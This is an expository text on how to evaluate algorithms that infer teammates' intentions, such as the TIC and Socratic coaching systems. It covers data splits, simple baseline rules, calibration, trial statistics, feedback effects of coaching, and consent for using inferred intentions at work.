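Saeb, Lonini and colleagues measured this effect in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (2017), using phone-sensor data from 30 people who were walking, sitting or doing one of four other activities. When they mixed everyone's records before splitting them into training and test sets, a program that identified the activity misclassified about 2% of the test records. When they tested it on people it had not seen, the error was 27% with data from two people and fell to about 7% with all 30. In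 *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), a program that detects Parkinson's disease from voice recordings ranked a patient above a healthy person 89% of the time with mixed recordings, but 69% with new people.

Seo and Unhelkar split their 2022 human data into training and test sets by run. If the split was random, about 68% of the box runs used for testing came from someone whose other run was in the training set, so the reported accuracy may be higher than it would be for new people.

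Saeb and colleagues stress that the right split between training and test data depends on the intended use. If the coach will be used with new teams, the tester should hold out whole teams, and if Alice belongs to two teams, both must go on the same side of the split. If the coach will be used with only one team, the tester can train on that team's early runs and test on later ones.

Researchers also have to choose settings, such as the prior or the alarm threshold, without looking at the test teams. De Luca, Varni and Passerini (2025), in *Boosting Team Modeling through Tempo-Relational Representation Learning*, use one team for these choices, another for the test and the rest for training, then repeat this for every pairing. With 12 teams, that means 132 rounds. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) also rules out using the test data for calibration. Even so, a researcher who keeps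 revising a method after seeing the test results gradually fits it to the test teams. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* recommends isolating a large test set from the start or running a preregistered replication.

The margin of error depends mainly on the number of teams. Suppose accuracy averages 85% over 12 teams, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between teams. The 95% interval then runs from about 79% to 91%. A tester who treated the teams' 1,680 steps as independent would get 83% to 87%. Even the wider interval is somewhat too narrow if the rounds share training data, a problem that *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) discusses.

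### Simple rules to beat

An accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a simple rule would be on the same runs. Three such rules are useful, each for a different reason.

A *uniform policy with the true intention dynamics* gives every action the same probability under every intention, so it shows how much of the accuracy comes from knowing when people change targets. In the simulated box task, it did as well as BTIL trained on 20 labelled runs. With people, the tester has to estimate the dynamics from the training teams' labels.

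The rule *the last intention continues* is a strong baseline because people keep most targets for many steps. For a fair comparison, it must get the same information as the algorithm. If both receive a report every five steps, the rule repeats the last report until the next one. If neither receives reports, the rule can only keep its first guess until an object changes hands. The rule's score will be too high if the tester also labelled steps by carrying earlier labels forward.

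The rule that the nearest object is the target needs no training. Suppose Alice carries a box for half the run, when her target is obviously the truck and the rule is always right. When her hands are empty, the rule picks the right box half the time, so it is right 75% of the time overall. An algorithm that is also always right while she carries a box, and scores 80% overall, is right only 60% of the time when her hands are empty. The tester should report accuracy for the empty-handed periods separately.

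The comparison should also include simpler learned models. De Luca and colleagues predicted which member of a four-person team raters would most see as its leader. Their full model, which uses the order of events and who speaks to whom, was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for a standard model that used each person's speech separately, without the order of events.

### What one accuracy figure hides

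Consider a 40-step run in which Alice changes her intention four times. She fetches the left box, carries it to the truck and sets off for the right box. On the way she turns towards the top box for four steps, then turns back. Three observers each get four steps wrong:

| Observer | Accuracy | Changes missed | Average delay | False changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices every change one step late | 90% | 0 of 4 | 1 step | 0 |
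| Misses the detour to the top box | 90% | 2 of 4 | 0 steps | 0 |
| Switches to a wrong target for a single step, four times | 90% | 0 of 4 | 0 steps | 8 |

The first observer would be good enough for most purposes. The second would be useless to a coach if Rob was waiting at the right box during the detour. The third would keep raising false alarms.

*Detection delay* is the number of steps between a real change of target and the observer's switch to the new target. If the observer doesn't make that switch before the next real change, it has missed the earlier one. Testers should report the typical delay, the share of changes missed and the number of false changes per run. They should also report the share of changes detected in time to be useful, such as before Rob has walked too far to turn back.

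These measures need accurately timed labels. If Alice's labels come from prompts every five steps, a perfect observer will often seem to detect a change before it happens. Changes that she reported unprompted or corrected in a replay are better for measuring delay.

The tester must also give the algorithm only the information it would have in actual use. Both papers by Seo and Unhelkar infer intentions from complete runs, so their accuracy figures apply to analysis done after the task is over. To test an algorithm that coaches a team during the task, the tester has to hide everything that happens after the current step.

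### Whether the probabilities are right

An algorithm's probabilities are *calibrated* if, among all the steps at which it gives a target a probability of 0.8, the person has that target 80% of the time. To check this, the tester groups the steps by predicted probability and calculates how often the person had the predicted target in each group.

Suppose there are two possible targets, and the algorithm gives its best guess a probability of 0.9 at each of 200 steps but is right at only 140 of them, or 70%. The *Brier score* penalizes this overconfidence. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the guess was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. Here it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as for an observer who always answers 50:50. If the algorithm had given the same guesses a probability of 0.7, the score would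 be 0.21.

Calibration alone isn't enough, because an observer who always gives each of three equally popular boxes a probability of 1/3 is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing. The tester should also check calibration separately for the steps just after a change, because overconfidence there can cancel out excessive caution elsewhere and make the average look fine.

### From two members to one verdict

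The algorithm is less reliable at inferring whether Alice and Rob have the same target than at inferring either one's target. Suppose there are two possible targets and the algorithm infers each member's correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. It is then right about whether the targets match if both inferences are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

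If the members really agree 90% of the time, 1,000 steps would look like this:

| | Algorithm reports "different" | Algorithm reports "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Targets differ (100 steps) | 82 | 18 |
| Targets match (900 steps) | 162 | 738 |

Only 82 of the 244 alarms (34%) are correct. The accuracy of the verdict is also misleading, because a program that always reported "same" would be right 90% of the time without finding a single mismatch. For half the alarms to be correct, the algorithm would have to infer each member's target correctly about 95% of the time. Having more possible targets barely helps, since with five targets, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, 36% of alarms are correct.

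Errors about the two members are often not independent, because a confusing scene can mislead the algorithm about both. With two targets and 90% accuracy for each member, the verdict could be right 80% of the time if the errors never coincide and 100% of the time if they always do. The tester therefore has to score the verdict directly.

The share of correct alarms also depends on how common mismatches are in the test data. In Seo and colleagues' operating-room simulation, surgeon and trainee misunderstood each other in just over half the runs, and about 65% of the early alarms were correct. If the same detector were used on teams that misunderstood each other in 10% of runs, about 16% of its early alarms would be correct.

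### Why task reward is the wrong test

Seo and Unhelkar warn that a high reward may only mean that the learned team has found one good way of doing the task. In an extreme case, a learned Alice goes to the nearest box whatever her hidden state is. She may finish quickly, but her actions have the same probabilities under every intention, so the model can't be used to infer the real Alice's intentions.

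A learned policy can also do the task badly and still support good inference. Suppose it does nothing 90% of the time, and steps left with probability 0.02 if the target is the left box and 0.001 if it is the right one. A team with this policy would run out of time. But when the real Alice steps left, that counts 20 to 1 in favour of the left box, because inference depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. This is how BTIL could infer intentions well in the box task even though a team following its learned policies never finished.

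### What can count as the truth

All these measures compare the algorithm with labels that may be wrong. If there are two possible targets, and the algorithm and the labels are each right 90% of the time with independent errors, they agree only 82% of the time, so the algorithm looks worse than it is. If they tend to share errors, such as those caused by hindsight, the algorithm looks better.

Psychologists have long disagreed about how well people can report their own mental processes. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a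 study of films. According to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, earlier comparisons typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70.

Some people might have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose. Morris and colleagues tested this by showing each person's choices to an observer and paying the observer for accuracy. The observers estimated the weights less accurately than the people who had made the choices, which suggests that people know something about their choices that their behaviour does not show. However, people were much less accurate about the method they had used to combine the attributes.

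These results support using self-reports as evidence, especially about preferences. They don't show how accurately Alice can report her target in the middle of a run. Naming the box she is walking towards is probably easier than estimating nine weights, but she may not have chosen one yet.

A tester can apply the same design to the box task. At step 12, Alice reports her target, and an observer who has watched the run so far guesses it. If her reports predict the next box she lifts better than the observer's guesses do, the reports contain information that her movements do not. The comparison is fair only if she can lift a box she hasn't reported and reporting a target doesn't make her stick to it.

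In some runs, the tester can also tell Alice over a headset which box to fetch and when to switch, then measure how often her reports match these instructions. People may act differently under instruction, so these runs should supplement ordinary ones. Testing beliefs needs a similar arrangement. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz point out that false beliefs can't be distinguished from correct ones without an authoritative record of the facts. The tester can create such a record by removing a box without Alice seeing.

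Two further checks need no labels from people. The first is to use the learned model to simulate team members with known intentions, then see whether the algorithm recovers those intentions. Morris and colleagues checked their fitting method this way. If an algorithm fails on simulated data that meet all its assumptions, it is unlikely to work on data from people.

The second check is to predict what held-out teams do next. At each step, the algorithm gives every box a probability of being the next one lifted, and the tester scores these probabilities once the lift happens. A model that includes intentions should predict better than one that leaves them out. Success is good evidence that the hidden states capture something real, but not that they are labelled correctly.

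### New partners, new layouts and a different list

Because people may act differently with a new partner or floor plan, the tester should hold out at least one type of partner and one floor plan from training. If accuracy falls, the states may be harder to infer in the new situation. To check this, the tester can train a second copy of the algorithm on other teams in that situation. If the explanation is right, the second copy will score poorly too.

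The number of intentions is also an assumption. The tester can train the model with four, five, six and eight intentions and see whether the conclusions hold. If mismatches occur in 17% of steps with five intentions but 9% with six, an analyst should not report either figure alone. If the algorithm learns unnamed states, the tester must use the validation teams to match them to names. Choosing the match that scores best on the test teams would inflate the measured accuracy, because some of the agreement would be due to chance.

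### A procedure for reviewers

1. Ask who will use the inferences, on which teams, and whether during or after the task. Check that the held-out data match that use.
2. Confirm that no test person appears in the training data, unless the system is meant for people it already knows.
3. Check that the researchers fixed the settings, state names and alarm threshold before they opened the test data.
4. Run the three simple rules on the test teams, with the same information that the algorithm had.
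5. Score the moments when the target is obvious separately from those when it is not.
6. Ask for detection delay, missed changes and false changes, with intervals based on the number of teams.
7. Plot predicted probabilities against how often they were right, both overall and just after changes.
8. Score the "same or different" verdict directly. Report the share of mismatches caught and the share of alarms that were correct, at the rate of mismatches expected in real use.
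9. Repeat the test with a new partner, a new layout and a different number of intentions.
10. Compare the labels with instructed targets or later lifts, and estimate how often the labels are wrong.

### Finding the cause of a failure

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate on familiar teams, poor on new ones | Learned personal habits, or harder test teams | Train on a few runs from the new teams and test on their other runs. Accuracy recovers if habits were the cause |
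| High accuracy, but short detours go unnoticed | Assumed rate of change too low, or moves that fit both targets | Raise the rate. If detours still go unnoticed, compare the action probabilities under the two targets |
| Inferred target keeps switching | Assumed rate of change too high, or an intention missing from the list | Add "something else" and see whether it takes over the unstable steps |
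| Confident but often wrong | Repeated evidence counted as new, or faulty labels | Use fewer frames per second, then check the remaining errors against instructed targets |
| Two targets regularly confused | Swapped names, or similar behaviour | Swap the names on the validation teams. Accuracy jumps if they were wrong |
| Accuracy falls with a new partner | Different behaviour towards that partner, or a harder situation | Train a second copy on other teams with that partner |
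| Members inferred well, but most alarms false | Rare mismatches, or errors that seldom coincide | Calculate the share expected from independent errors and compare it with the actual share |
| Good reward, poor inference | Same policy under every intention, or wrong intention dynamics | Fix each intention in turn and see whether the simulated behaviour changes |

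## Using the inferences while the team is working

A coach or robot teammate has to act on its inferences while Alice and Rob are still walking. Even a correct inference isn't always worth mentioning. If they are heading for different boxes but will see each other in two steps, they may resolve the mismatch sooner than they could read a message.

### When a coach should speak

In their 2023 study, Seo and colleagues present a rule for this decision as part of a method called Task-time Interventions for Improving Collaboration (TIC). After every move, the coach does the following:

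1. It runs a filter to find each member's most probable intention. Together these intentions form x̂.
2. It uses the learned behaviour model to estimate the *return* g(x̂ | s), the total discounted reward that the team can expect if it carries on from state s with those intentions.
3. It finds the combination of intentions x* with the highest return.
4. It recommends x* only if g(x* | s) − g(x̂ | s) > c + δ, where c is the cost of an interruption and δ is a threshold.

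Nobody has to list which intentions fit together, because the returns show how much each combination would help or hurt this particular team.

Socratic, the 2025 coaching system, uses the same rule. For the box task, Seo and colleagues set the cost of advice to 1 step and the threshold to 5, so the gain has to exceed 6 steps. Suppose Alice is heading for the left box and Rob for the right one, and the model predicts that they will finish at step 70, or at step 62 if both go left. Ignoring discounting, the gain is 8 steps, so the coach gives advice. If Rob is about to come into Alice's view and they would finish at step 67 without advice, the gain is 5 steps, so the coach gives none. That gain is still larger than the cost, but the threshold leaves a margin for errors in the model and the inferred intentions.

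The basic rule ignores how certain those intentions are. Suppose there is a 0.55 probability that the two have different targets, which would make the gain 8, and a 0.45 probability that they agree, which would make it zero. The average gain is 4.4, but the rule uses 8 and the coach speaks. TIC also has two versions that use the probabilities. In one, the coach speaks only if the probability of the most probable intentions is high enough, so with a minimum of 0.6 it would stay silent here. In the other, the coach applies the rule to every possible combination of intentions and speaks if the combinations that warrant advice have a total probability above 0.5. Here that total is 0.55, so it would speak.

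None of these versions averages the gain itself. This omission matters when a mistake is unlikely but serious. If there is a 0.3 probability that a trainee has misunderstood a dose, and correcting the mistake would be worth 100, the average gain is 30, but a coach using any of the three versions would say nothing. A coach for surgery should therefore average the gains instead.

The rule also compares speaking now with never speaking, and ignores the option of waiting a step. If Alice's next move will show which box she wants, waiting may set the team back one step but avoid a needless interruption. Seo and colleagues use approximate rules because they consider the best timing too hard to compute.

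### What changes once the coach has spoken

Seo (2024) points out in *AI-Assisted Human Teamwork* that intentions in the training demonstrations change only through the members' own dynamics, while the intentions a coach tracks also change in response to its advice. TIC allows for this by assuming that each member accepts a recommendation with a fixed probability, which is 0.9 in Socratic.

In the filtering example, the probability that Alice wanted the left box had fallen to 0.23 after four moves. If the coach recommends the left box, the probability becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.23 = 0.92. Without this correction it would be 0.28, and the coach would probably repeat its advice immediately. If Alice steps right twice after the advice, the probability falls to 0.75 and then to 0.37, so the coach can detect that she probably hasn't followed it.

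The calculation requires a list of named intentions. Without one, a coach can recommend only actions, such as a step to the left, which may suit several targets. Seo proposes modeling how people revise their intentions after this less direct advice.

### Results with simulated teams

Seo and colleagues tested TIC on four simulated tasks in which team members had limited views. Three were versions of the box, clean-up and flood tasks, and in the fourth, three rescuers responded to a blackout. They trained BTIL on up to 500 runs of each task. The filter inferred the right intention at over 80% of steps in the box and flood tasks, and at about 60% in the other two. The researchers attribute the lower figures to a shortage of data. The clean-up task has about 135,000 states, compared with 40,000 in the box task, and a blackout run lasts only about 15 steps.

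They then ran each version of the rule 100 times per task. With a suitable threshold, TIC raised the team's reward in all four tasks with relatively few interruptions. A central program that told everyone what to do at every step earned the highest reward, but with many more interruptions. No version of the rule was consistently best, and raising the threshold did not have a steady effect. Seo and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the version and threshold by simulating the team in question.

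The simulated members always took the coach's advice, and their hand-written behaviour left the coach plenty to correct. In the box task, each member picked one of three boxes at random, so they started with different targets in two thirds of runs. A member who reached a box and saw no teammate there changed target with probability 0.1 per step. When both were waiting at different boxes, it took 5.3 steps on average for one of them to change target. The coach would help less with people who look for their partner sooner.

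The rule would also require a lot of computation for larger teams, because the coach needs a return for every combination of task state and intentions. The box task, with four possible targets per member, already has about 640,000 combinations.

### The Socratic trial

Socratic uses this method to coach people. It compares plans using a learned model that often failed to complete the intended subtask in simulation, and these failures could affect its advice. Seo and colleagues report success rates of 59% and 45% for the two bridges in the flood task, so the coach might recommend the first bridge partly because the model reaches it more often.

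For the trial, 73 people opened the experiment online and 61 finished it. Seo and colleagues analysed the first 30 in the coached group and the first 30 in the uncoached group. Each person worked with a robot teammate and did a tutorial, one practice run without coaching and three test runs of each task. The trial no longer included the labelling screen. Coached participants saw a speech balloon that normally read "Keep up the good work." When the coach intervened, the website paused the task, displayed a recommendation and circled the suggested place in red. Participants had to click "Confirm" to continue, but did not have to follow the advice.

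The box-task score is the reward minus one point per interruption. The flood-task score is the number of people rescued out of seven, with no deduction for interruptions. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Uncoached | Coached | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box task score | 78.6 (21.7) | 90.8 (8.4) | 3.9 (1.7) |
| Flood score | 5.3 (1.7) | 6.1 (1.5) | 2.3 (2.1) |

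Box-task scores varied much less with coaching, which suggests that the coach mainly prevented very slow runs. If the number of interruptions is an average per run, coached teams finished at about step 55 and uncoached teams at about step 71. The coached teams would lose this advantage if each interruption really took up about four steps instead of one. The website paused the task while participants read the advice, but a flood or an operation would continue during an interruption.

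Participants' opinions of the coach were favourable for the box task and mixed for the flood task. Across six statements about qualities such as the coach's intelligence, trustworthiness and effectiveness, 77.8% of responses were positive for the box task (average rating 3.81 out of 5) and 57.8% for the flood task (3.28). The weakest result was for timeliness in the flood task, the only statement for which positive responses did not outnumber negative ones. One participant complained that a late suggestion wasted a few moves.

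Both groups also rated the robot and the team. Seo and colleagues found no significant differences in these ratings and conclude that the two groups had similar impressions of the robot. But one of the statements was "The team worked fluently together", and coaching should have raised its rating. Although the coached teams performed better, their participants did not rate them as clearly more fluent. Coached participants gave the statement 3.43 for the box task and 3.27 for the flood, compared with 3.23 and 3.30 in the other group.

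### How strong the statistics are

Each group of 30 people produced 90 runs of each task, three per person, and runs by the same person are not independent. Seo and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the box task and p < 0.01 for the flood task, but they don't say which test they used or whether they compared runs or people.

A standard t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives these results if all 90 runs are independent. If each person's three runs were exactly alike, each group would have only 30 independent results, and the p-values would rise to about 0.007 and 0.06. If the standard deviations describe individual runs and a person's runs correlate at 0.5, the p-values would be about 0.001 and 0.02. The benefit in the box task holds up under all these assumptions, but the evidence from the flood task is weaker. Seo and colleagues could settle the question by averaging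 each person's runs before comparing the groups.

### What made the coached teams better

The trial shows that the coaching system as a whole helped, but it does not show that inferring intentions was the reason. The coach observes the whole floor and participants do not, so its recommendations gave them information that the control group could not get. The recommendations also gave Alice a definite target, which may help even if the coach infers nothing about her intentions.

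A much simpler coach might have done as well as Socratic. It could tell both Alice and the robot which box is next, at the start and after each of the first two deliveries. That takes three interruptions per run, fewer than Socratic's 3.9, and doesn't require modeling anyone's mind. Socratic may also have interrupted teams whose members were already following the same plan. When mismatches are rare, even fairly accurate inference produces mostly false alarms, and Seo and colleagues do not report how many of the interruptions were justified.

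A follow-up trial could separate the explanations by adding groups:

| Added group | What comparing it with the coached group would show |
|---|---|
| Sees the whole floor, without a coach | Whether advice helps people who already have the information |
| Hears an announcement of each box | Whether inferring intentions is better than a fixed plan |
| Gets the same pauses without recommendations | Whether the content of the advice matters |
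| Has a coach that reads participants' reported targets | How much errors of inference cost, if reporting does not itself change behaviour |

The announcement group is the most important, because it would show whether inferring intentions is worth the trouble.

Even a successful follow-up would not show whether Socratic helps two people working together. Human partners may disagree with the advice or with each other, and both may learn to predict the coach.

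### Acting to find out what someone wants

A robot teammate that is unsure what a person wants can ask, as BALI did about twice per cooking run, or act so that the person's next move reveals the answer. Suppose Rob doesn't know which of two boxes Alice wants, considers them equally likely, and would waste four steps by going to the wrong one. Guessing wastes two steps on average, so asking is better if it takes only one step of Alice's time and she answers clearly.

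But suppose Rob can first do a job that helps with either box, and by the time he finishes, Alice's next move will let him identify her target correctly 90% of the time. Doing the job first wastes only 0.4 steps on average. If he had to walk two steps out of his way to get that information, the total would be 2.4 steps, and asking would be better.

Ghose and colleagues built a robot that looks for such jobs and tries to bring the person to a critical decision point while still making progress. For example, salad and stew share many ingredients. If the robot finishes gathering the shared ones, the person has to add the kale to the bowl or the pan, which reveals the dish. The robot looks four moves ahead, considers the five most likely actions at each move, and favours actions that suit many recipes and lead to an informative response.

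In a simulated kitchen, the robot and a person took turns to make one of 30 dishes, which needed 18.7 steps on average. The researchers ran each method three times on every dish.

| Method | Extra steps per run |
|---|---|
| Steers towards revealing choices, using the full history | 0.70 |
| Seeks the largest change in its estimate of the goal | 7.02 |
| Steers towards revealing choices, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
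| Bayesian Delegation, adapted to taking turns | 11.0 |

The full method also settled on the right dish earlier than the others, at around the halfway point. Without a memory of what had already happened, the robot fetched combinations that no recipe uses, such as a glass and the salt. When Ghose and colleagues removed the preference for widely useful actions, the robot became much worse at identifying the dish. With only that preference, it predicted well but put off the specific steps the dish needed.

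The simulated person made the task easier by following the same recipes used to train the robot's goal predictor, without making mistakes or changing dishes. The researchers had trained the predictor on 10,000 valid action sequences for each recipe. Neither partner could wait, and every action took the same time whoever did it. In the two demonstrations with a real robot, a researcher played the cook. The full method added one extra step in one demonstration and three in the other, compared with seven to ten for the other methods.

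The study therefore does not show how much this behaviour inconveniences a real user. Asking many questions is a burden, as Ghose and colleagues say, and may interrupt another conversation. But if the robot steers by taking all the jobs that suit any dish, the person has to do the distinctive ones, perhaps earlier than they would like, and someone who hasn't decided what to cook may have to decide sooner. A count of extra steps doesn't measure these effects, so a trial with ordinary users should also ask whether they felt rushed and whether they got to do the jobs they wanted.

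### When the model changes the behaviour it was trained on

A behaviour model trained on uncoached runs becomes less accurate once a coach starts using it. People may follow bad advice, stop checking on each other because they expect a warning, or learn to ignore a coach that interrupts too often.

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) suggests that people readily follow an AI assistant. Seventeen people searched for targets in a virtual-reality drone task under a heavy workload. One assistant was fast, and the other was slower but more accurate. When the advice was misleading, people were right 50.2% of the time with the fast assistant and 61.1% with the slow one. Pooling the responses of eight people raised accuracy to 100% with the slow assistant but only 74.1% with the fast one, which suggests that people with the fast assistant tended to make the same mistakes. The assistants differed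 in both speed and accuracy, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

A coach should therefore not treat obedience as a sign that its advice was right. If it mistakenly sends Alice to the left box and she goes, her steps will seem to confirm that the left box is her target, but they are not evidence of where she was heading before the advice.

Retraining the model on coached runs can make the coaching worse. Suppose a mismatch delays a team by eight steps when nobody points it out, but only two when the coach does. If the researcher retrains the model on coached runs without recording the advice, the model will predict that the team recovers quickly without help. It will then estimate the gain from speaking at about two steps, which is below the limit of six, so the coach will stop speaking when the team has come to rely on it.

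Several precautions help:

- **Record the advice.** Save its time, content and recipient, and let the intention dynamics depend on it. The model can then learn separately how people behave with and without advice.
- **Sometimes withhold it.** Where mistakes are harmless, the coach can stay silent in a random tenth of the cases in which it would have spoken. At 3.9 cases per run, it would take about 260 runs to collect 100 examples of what teams do without help. These also show whether the advice is still useful. In surgery, this belongs in a simulator.
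- **Estimate how often each person accepts advice.** A researcher could treat the initial 0.9 as if the person had followed 9 of 10 recommendations. If Alice follows 4 of the next 10, the estimate falls to 13 / 20 = 0.65. Only advice that conflicts with her inferred target should count, since she might have gone to the recommended box anyway.
- **Test the team without the coach again.** Comparing uncoached runs before and after a period of coaching shows whether the members have learned to coordinate or have become dependent.

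A robot that adapts creates a similar problem. If Rob learns to do the shared jobs first, Alice may start to wait for him to finish them, and a model trained on earlier runs will wrongly classify her waiting as indecision. The researcher should save the version of Rob's program used in each run and update the program only between sessions. The model should also take Rob's earlier actions into account. Otherwise, it could infer that Alice prefers jobs she did only because Rob left them for her.

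### Consent and the use of inferred intentions

The people who supplied Socratic's training data gave informed consent under a protocol approved by an ethics board, and they reported their own targets. An employee whose workplace installs a coach may find it harder to refuse, and the system would infer intentions that the employee never reported.

Some of these methods also work on people who are trying to hide their intentions. In a second experiment, Ghose and colleagues had a robot play hide-and-seek. The robot showed itself to drive the hider towards a revealing spot, then moved out of sight to watch which way the hider went. When a researcher controlled the hider, the robot caught the hider in 27 time steps on average, while two simpler strategies took 24 and 39 steps longer. Both players in a game have agreed to this, but a robot that provokes someone at work into revealing a goal more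 clearly needs that person's agreement than one that only watches.

The error rates are also too high for judging individuals. A filter that is right at 80% of steps infers the wrong target from Alice's route at about 19 steps of a 95-step run. A manager reading the log could mistake these errors for Alice repeatedly ignoring the plan. She can quickly reject a wrong suggestion during the task, but she may never get the chance to correct a wrong entry in a performance review. Employers should therefore keep inferred intentions out of such reviews and let team members see and dispute what the system has recorded about them.
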